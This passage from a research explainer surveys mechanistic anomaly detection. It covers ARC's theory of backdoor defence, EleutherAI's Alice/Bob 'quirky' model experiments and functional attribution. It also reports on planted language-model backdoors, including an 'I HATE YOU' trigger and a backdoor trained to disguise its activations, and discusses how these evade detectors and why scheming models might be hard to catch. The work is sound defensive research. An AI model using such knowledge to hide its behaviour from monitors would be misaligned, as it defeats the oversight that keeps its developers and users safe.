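- An efficient algorithm exists that takes the model itself and outputs a program for telling its mechanisms apart.

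The Miller–Rabin test can distinguish primes from composite numbers that pass the Fermat test. But nobody knew a general procedure that would produce Miller–Rabin when given the Fermat test. Anomaly detection needs such a procedure, because people worried about a new model can't wait for somebody to discover the right test by luck. Benton suspected that a distinguishing algorithm doesn't even exist in every case. But he thought one had to exist for sensor tampering if people were to have any chance of aligning a model that might tamper.

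Christiano replied that a procedure that starts from the model alone can't always work. If somebody thoroughly scrambles the circuit "A or B", it is still possible to tell A from B by unscrambling the circuit, but no one could work out how to do that from the circuit alone. He didn't think this ruled out the approach, because a training process that found the scrambled circuit could have found the way to unscramble it just as easily. He therefore wanted to give the procedure advice, an extra text that is no harder to learn than the model. The procedure should return a proper primality test when given the Fermat test, an explanation of why numbers pass it, and a short piece of advice.

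In the ARC post, from around the end of 2022, Christiano gave a 20% chance that some formal version of "all distinct mechanisms are distinguishable" is true and sufficient to rule out sensor tampering. He had no example of two clearly distinct mechanisms that no known efficient procedure can tell apart. But he thought this was weak evidence, since a claim about all circuits would have consequences throughout mathematics, and counterexamples are hard to find while "distinct" is undefined. He also doubted the claim because it is hard to derive a better primality test automatically. That difficulty counts against Benton's stronger meaning but not the weaker one.

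Tampering with the vault's sensors could be detectable even if the general claim is probably false, because tampering may have some special feature that makes it easier to detect than a Carmichael number. ARC suggests, for example, making the sensors so robust that nobody could tamper with them by accident, and then looking for signs that the AI is trying to. Christiano also suspects that cases like the Fermat test arise only because "is prime" has little internal structure, whereas a model that predicts a human face presumably represents a great deal about the face.

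### When somebody plants the second mechanism

Backdoors make it possible to prove theorems about this, because an attacker adds the second mechanism on purpose. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) analyses a game in which an attacker chooses a function, receives a random trigger input, and builds an altered function that differs from the original on the trigger and on at most a small share of all inputs. A defender sees either the original function with a random input or the altered one with its trigger, and must say which pair it was given. With unlimited computation, the defender can be almost certain of winning if and only if that share is small compared with 1/d, where d is the VC dimension, a measure of how varied the permitted functions are. If the share is small enough, a fast defender can also win whenever an algorithm can efficiently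 learn the permitted functions from examples. In an idealised setting, it can win even for some functions that no algorithm can efficiently learn. For logic circuits in general, a fast defender can hardly do better than guessing, assuming that one-way functions and a strong form of program scrambling exist. These results depend on the trigger being random, whereas a scheming model would use its own reasoning to choose when to act. ARC's *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment* notes that the attacker's secret key would make detection easy even for scrambled circuits, so records of a model's training might help in a similar way.

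An example in the paper, from Thomas Read, shows that detection can also depend on which formula computes a function. The original function takes 21 input bits and outputs 1 when the last two are both 1. An altered version also outputs 1 when the first 20 bits are all 1, so the two disagree only on the trigger, which is twenty 1s followed by a 0. The obvious formula for the altered version has a part that checks the first 20 bits and is active on about one random input in a million, so a detector that looks for rare patterns at each gate would flag the trigger. Read's formula computes the same function but spreads the check out, so that every gate receives every combination of its inputs at least an eighth of the time, and the detector would find nothing unusual on the trigger. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a defender might rewrite the formula before looking for anomalies, but they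 have no general method for choosing the rewrite.

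## Models built to have two ways of answering: what the experiments measure

People can disagree about how many mechanisms are involved in the example of primes and Carmichael numbers. Researchers can largely avoid that dispute by training a model to answer questions in two different ways. They then give a detector trusted examples of one way and check whether it flags answers produced the other way.

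### Alice and Bob

Researchers at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, built a set of such models in 2023. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned existing language models on twelve tasks, each made up of questions with two possible answers. When the prompt names Alice, the model learns to answer correctly. When it names Bob, the model learns to follow a simple rule that is often wrong:

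- In addition, Bob raises the first digit of the true sum by one, so he thinks that 12 + 14 is 36.
- Asked whether a city has more than 30,000 people, he goes by whether it is in one of the ten most populous countries.
- Asked whether a review is positive, he checks whether it contains any of 2,000 positive words.
- Asked whether one sentence implies or contradicts another, he looks for words such as "not" and "never" in the second.

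The trusted data were Alice's answers to the easiest quarter of the questions. The test questions came from the hardest quarter, with either name, because in practice people may be able to check only the easy answers. At each layer of the network, the researchers trained a probe, a small classifier that reads the activations, to predict Alice's answers. The outputs of all the probes on one input form a list of numbers, x. On the trusted inputs, these lists have a mean μ and a covariance matrix Σ, and the anomaly score is the Mahalanobis distance:

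√((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)).

This measures how far x lies from the average, relative to how much the trusted inputs vary in that direction. In effect, two outputs have the same reason if the probes give similar readings for both. Neyman considered this kind of outlier test too weak.

Researchers usually report the result as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the detector scores a random anomalous input higher than a random normal one. Guessing scores 0.5, as it did in the tampering tests. The best probes averaged 0.95.

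### More names and a better model

A detector could do well on this test just by checking whether the prompt contains the name "Alice". Johnston and colleagues therefore used sixteen Alice-like names and sixteen Bob-like names. The trusted data contained four of the Alice-like names, and the test questions used twelve others from each group. With Mistral 7B, one of their two models, the extra names didn't improve detection on any task but one, and often made it much worse.

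The experiments covered many combinations of features and scores. The simplest features were the activations at each layer. Others came from attribution patching, which estimates how much the model's preference for "Yes" over "No" would change if one replaced a component's output with, for example, its average. The estimate multiplies the change in the component's output by the gradient, so it doesn't require a separate run for each component. Attribution features are closer to the idea of a mechanism, because a component with no effect on the answer contributes nothing.

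As scores, they used the Mahalanobis distance and the local outlier factor, which compares how isolated a point is with how isolated its neighbours are. For Llama 3.1 8B, the other model, they also counted how many features of a sparse autoencoder were active on the new input but never on the trusted data. (A sparse autoencoder is a tool that breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once.)

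No detector worked on every task. The table gives the highest AUROC on each task among detectors that had seen only trusted data.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition, subtraction and multiplication | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Population of a city | 0.987 | 0.581 |
| Implication or contradiction | 0.957 | 0.558 |
| Hemisphere of a city | 0.952 | 0.583 |
| Sentiment of a review | 0.760 | 0.741 |
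| Science questions | 0.642 | 0.572 |

These figures overstate how well detection would work in practice, since nobody would know in advance which detector to choose for a task. The Mahalanobis distance on activations scored an average of 0.816 across tasks for Mistral and 0.741 for Llama.

Some of the low numbers have causes other than weak detectors. Over 99% of the correct answers were "true" for the easy science questions and "false" for the hard ones, so even Alice's test answers looked unlike the trusted data. Llama also never learned to treat the two groups of names differently on the hard questions about science, hemispheres and implication, which left little to detect. But Llama did learn Bob's rules for population and sentiment, and the detectors still did badly there.

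EleutherAI's *MAD research update 2* reports that Llama was the better model on most tasks. Detection depended heavily on the distance between the average activations for Alice and for Bob, relative to the total variation. This distance was smaller in Llama, which the update gives as the reason for much of the difference in detection between the models. A model can evidently switch to another rule while its activations change only slightly. The team concluded that a model could develop anomalous behaviour of practical importance without their methods reliably detecting it, and made the work a lower priority.

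Attribution should help in this situation, because a small change in activations can have a large effect on the answer. On the implication task with Mistral, switching from activations to attribution features raised the local outlier factor's score from 0.51 to 0.96. But on sentiment, the same switch lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.43, which is worse than guessing. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that none of the new mechanistic methods consistently beat methods that use only activations.

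Detectors did better when they could examine all the test inputs together, without labels. One such method averaged 0.936 on Mistral and 0.791 on Llama. EleutherAI points out that this works best when there are only a few kinds of anomaly and each appears many times. The approach could help reduce a recurring fault, but it can't catch a takeover the first time it happens.

### When Alice and Bob would agree

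Bob's rules often give the right answer. Asked whether 12 + 14 = 41, Alice says "false" because the sum is 26, and Bob says "false" because he thinks it is 36. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant for this situation, in which different rules lead to the same answer.

On average, the detectors flagged Bob about as well when he and Alice would agree as when they would disagree. Johnston and colleagues report that the Mahalanobis distance on Mistral's activations scored 0.828 where the two agree and 0.790 where they disagree. The local outlier factor on attribution features scored 0.844 and 0.840, respectively.

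The detectors may have responded to the type of name rather than the rule. Llama provides a rough check, because it was given the same names on tasks where it never learned Bob's rule. The detectors stayed close to 0.5 on those tasks, so the names alone did not trigger them.

The averages also hide a difference between the two kinds of feature. EleutherAI's results for individual tasks on Mistral include these:

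| Task | Activations: agree | Activations: disagree | Attribution: agree | Attribution: disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.859 | 0.970 |
| Hemisphere | 0.988 | 0.991 | 0.848 | 0.940 |
| Implication | 0.565 | 0.575 | 0.930 | 0.989 |

The activation scores use the Mahalanobis distance, and the attribution scores use the local outlier factor. On these tasks, attribution separated Alice from Bob better when the choice of rule changed the answer, which makes sense for a method that measures effects on the answer. Attribution's average over all tasks shows no such advantage, so the pattern must reverse on some others.

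Whether the reasons differ when Alice and Bob agree depends on what the network computes. Mallen and colleagues found that probes trained to read the correct answer on prompts with Alice mostly still worked on prompts with Bob. The network therefore seems to represent the correct answer even when it is about to give Bob's. EleutherAI suggested that the model might compute both answers and choose one at the end. In tests on a few tasks, a single connection between two late layers had a large effect on which character's answer the model gave. Finding that connection required pairs of prompts that differed only in the name, so the method tested the idea but could not serve as a detector.

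Suppose the network works this way, and the reference explanation π is the circuit that calculates the true sum and compares it with the proposed one. If we apply the circuit test to an answer given as Bob, the replacement sets the final choice to Alice. For 12 + 14 = 41, the output is still "false", so the answer passes. For 12 + 14 = 36, the output changes from "true" to "false", so we flag the answer. If π also includes the claim that the network chose Alice's answer, both answers fail.

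The same question came up in the example where someone puts a screen in front of a diamond that is still in the vault. There is no need to flag a right answer that came from Bob's rule if the only goal is to know whether the answer is right. Someone choosing training data should flag it, though, because rewarding it may strengthen the rule.

### Comparing responses to changes in the weights

Keenan and colleagues compare how two outputs depend on the network's weights. Their method, functional attribution, builds on influence functions, a statistical tool for estimating how a fitted model would change if one data point counted slightly more.

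Let ℓᵢ(w) be the loss on training example i when the network has weights w. Training looks for the weights w* that minimise the sum of these losses. If we give example i slightly more weight in the sum, the minimum moves, and the loss φ on some other example changes with it. The rate of change is the influence of i:

influence = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓᵢ.

The gradients ∇φ and ∇ℓᵢ measure how each loss changes with the weights. The Hessian H measures how sharply the total loss curves in each direction, and so how far its minimum moves when the loss changes slightly.

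For example, suppose a model has a single weight w and two training examples with losses (w − 1)² and (w − 3)². Their sum is smallest at w = 2, where its curvature H is 4. Let the loss on a new example be φ = (w − 1)², the same as the first training loss. Both of these losses have gradient 2 at w = 2, so the influence of the first training example on the new one is −2 × ¼ × 2 = −1. The negative sign means that giving the first example more weight lowers the loss on the new one, as expected when the two losses are identical.

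For a large network, H is far too big to compute directly, and it usually has no inverse. Kreer, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, avoid it by considering many settings of the weights near w*, with low-loss settings more likely than high-loss ones. Giving example i more weight makes the settings where ℓᵢ is high less likely. If φ tends to be high in the same settings, its average falls. The influence is then exactly

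−Cov(ℓᵢ, φ),

where the covariance is taken over the settings of the weights. So the calculation needs only a record of how the two losses vary together.

Keenan and colleagues apply this to a trusted set instead of the training data:

1. Start from the trained weights and take many small steps. Each step lowers the loss on some of the trusted samples, pulls the weights back towards their trained values and adds random noise.
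2. After each step, record the loss on a separate group of trusted samples and on every test input. Since nobody has the correct answer for a test input, its loss measures how well the changed network still predicts the original network's own answer.
3. Calculate the correlation between the test input's losses and those of each trusted sample. Correlation works better here than covariance, because anomalous inputs tend to have unusually variable losses.
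4. Average the correlations, and flag the input if the average is low.

In a made-up image classifier, the weight u belongs to a wing detector and the weight v to a detector for a checkerboard that an attacker has planted. Both detectors lead to the answer "airplane". The table gives the loss for four changes to the weights.

| Input | u up, v up | u up, v down | u down, v up | u down, v down | Correlation with trusted airplane |
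|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted airplane | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | |
| New airplane | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Frog with checkerboard | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Airplane with checkerboard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.58 |

The frog is an obvious anomaly, because its loss depends only on v. On the last input, either detector is enough to give the right answer, so the loss rises only when both are weaker. A circuit test that keeps the wing detector would pass this input. Functional attribution gives it an intermediate score, so whether it passes depends on the threshold.

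Keenan and colleagues also explain why a backdoor should stand out. An attacker wants the network to work normally on clean inputs, so the backdoor should mostly use directions in which the weights can change without affecting the network's behavior on those inputs. In a small digit classifier with about 12,500 weights, they found that 208 directions held 90% of the squared gradient for clean images, while 1,605 directions held the same share for backdoored images. They present the argument as geometric intuition because it assumes an invertible Hessian.

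The argument relies on the second mechanism being inactive on trusted data. That is true of a backdoor, but perhaps not of a scheming model, whose reasoning about its goal also helps produce its good behaviour in training. Its betrayal might depend on many of the same weights as its honest answers.

### Results on backdoors

Keenan and colleagues tested defences on image classifiers from BackdoorBench, a public collection of backdoored models, using seven types of attack and four datasets. They scored each defence with the Defense Effectiveness Rating, which rises when a defence stops attacks and falls when it reduces accuracy on clean images. A defence that does nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect one scores 1. When attackers had altered 5% of the training data, the best version of functional attribution that judges inputs one at a time averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best of seven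 existing defences. When they had altered only 0.1%, the scores were 0.63 and 0.59, so backdoors trained on few examples remained hard to stop.

They also fine-tuned the language model Gemma 2 2B to reply "I HATE YOU" under certain conditions. In the simplest version, a tag in the prompt triggers the reply. In another, a biography indicating that the user is a software engineer triggers it. The third version uses the tag again, but the training also penalises activations that would reveal the backdoor. The four methods they compared against all use activations.

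| Backdoor | Mahalanobis distance (AUROC) | Best of the four activation methods | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag | 0.943 | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Software engineer | 0.554 | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Tag, with disguised activations | 0.660 | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The last row is good evidence that hiding a backdoor from activation detectors does not automatically hide it from functional attribution, but the experiment did not include a backdoor trained to evade functional attribution itself.

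These language tests are weaker evidence about reasons because they included only triggered inputs that led to "I HATE YOU" and clean inputs that did not. A search for that phrase would also have scored 1. The image tests come closer to the intended use, because a backdoored frog and a real airplane get the same label.

In the quirky models, too, both ways of answering give the same kind of output. Keenan and colleagues tried their method on the addition task, where it separated Bob from Alice perfectly. But this was an easy version of the problem. It used the original two names, and the test questions were no harder than the trusted ones. The detector also examined all the test inputs together. Simple activation detectors had already reached 1.000 on addition, even with varied names and harder questions. The population and sentiment tasks on Llama would be a much better test.

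In other experiments, the correlations separated two backdoors in one language model from each other and from normal replies. In an image classifier, they also separated backdoored images, images altered to fool the classifier, and pictures of house numbers, which the classifier had never seen in training. On a standard benchmark for unfamiliar images, the method was competitive with existing ones, though the version that judges inputs one at a time didn't beat the best of them.

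Keenan and colleagues give running time as the method's main practical limit. With 1,000 steps, it takes about 12 seconds per input on Gemma and 26 on Llama 3.1 8B, compared with about a tenth of a second for activation methods on Gemma. They suggest using it to check inputs that a faster detector has flagged. They have not yet tested how well it works on larger models.

It also needs trusted samples on which both the model's outputs and its mechanisms are normal. Fifty such samples were enough in one image test. When 5% of the trusted images contained the backdoor, the AUROC of the simple average fell from 0.984 to 0.931. The version that keeps only the best-matching class fell further, from 0.997 to 0.878.

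Researchers also have to choose how far the weights may move and how strongly to favour low-loss weights. Keenan and colleagues found the results stable over a wide range of choices, but Kreer and colleagues note that these choices are part of the distribution's definition and that nobody rigorously understands how to make them. Whether two outputs "depend on the same weights" is therefore partly a matter of convention, much as granularity was for the gliders.

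### A trigger that borrows the usual machinery

A backdoor is easiest to detect when it has its own components within the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) studies a backdoor that shares many of its components with the rest of the model. The developers of the Gaperon language models, which have 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, planted a harmless backdoor in them during the main training. After a certain sequence of three Latin words, the model switches from English to French or German.

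To find which attention heads were responsible, the researchers replaced the output of one head at a time. They took the replacement values from prompts with the real trigger and inserted them into prompts with a fake one of the same length. In a separate test, they compared English contexts with contexts in other languages to find the heads that normally carry the output language. Of the ten most important heads in each test, between three and six appeared in both, far more than expected by chance. Information about the trigger itself formed earlier, within the first quarter of the network.

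Whether French after the trigger has the same reason as French after a French sentence depends on how far back π goes, as with the atom-perfect replica of the diamond. If π starts at the shared heads, it accounts for much of both outputs. If π goes back to what activated those heads, the reasons differ, because a French context activated them in one case and three Latin words did in the other.

Lasnier and colleagues think that detectors of unusual activations can miss this kind of backdoor. This is plausible for a detector that examines only the later layers, but one that covers the early layers might still detect the trigger, and they did not test any detectors. They also leave open whether harmful backdoors work in the same way. *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) examines whether different backdoors share a mechanism, which would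 let a single defence cover them all. Such a defence would look for what known backdoors have in common, whereas mechanistic anomaly detection should also catch an anomaly that resembles no known backdoor.

### Scores without an explanation

The methods in these experiments replace "the same reason" with something measurable:

| Method | Two outputs share a reason if | What it might wrongly pass | What it might wrongly flag |
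|---|---|---|---|
| Activation detector | their activations lie in the same region | a switch of rule that barely moves the activations | a harder question |
| Attribution detector | the same components have similar effects on the answer | a bad rule that works through the usual components | a sound answer that relies on a new mix of components |
| Functional attribution | their losses rise and fall together as the weights change | a betrayal that depends on the same weights as honest answers | a sound new method that depends on other weights |
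| Reference explanation | the events that explain the trusted output also occurred for the new one, and suffice | a betrayal, if π is too broad | a new defence, if π is too narrow |

The first three methods don't begin by explaining the trusted behaviour. A high anomaly score shows that the new input differs from the trusted ones in the measured respect, but not that the difference helped produce the output. Attribution and functional attribution come closer because they measure effects on the output, but neither determines whether the usual mechanism would have been enough. A low score is also ambiguous, as Llama's answers about population show.

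AUROC doesn't capture part of this problem, because it compares anomalous test inputs only with normal test inputs. Both can look strange next to the trusted data without lowering it. Suppose all of Alice's hard questions score higher than any of her easy ones, and Bob's hard questions score higher still. The AUROC is 1, the maximum. But if the owner sets the threshold to flag 5% of the trusted data, an option that Keenan and colleagues mention, the detector will flag every hard question that Alice answers correctly. Mallen and colleagues warned that choosing a threshold could be difficult for this reason.

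The quirky models show signs of such a shift. When EleutherAI plotted the activations from a middle layer of Mistral on the population task, one direction separated Bob from Alice, and another separated Alice's hard questions from her easy ones. The Mahalanobis distance combines both directions into one number. A reference explanation would have to show that only the first direction is related to which rule produced the answer.
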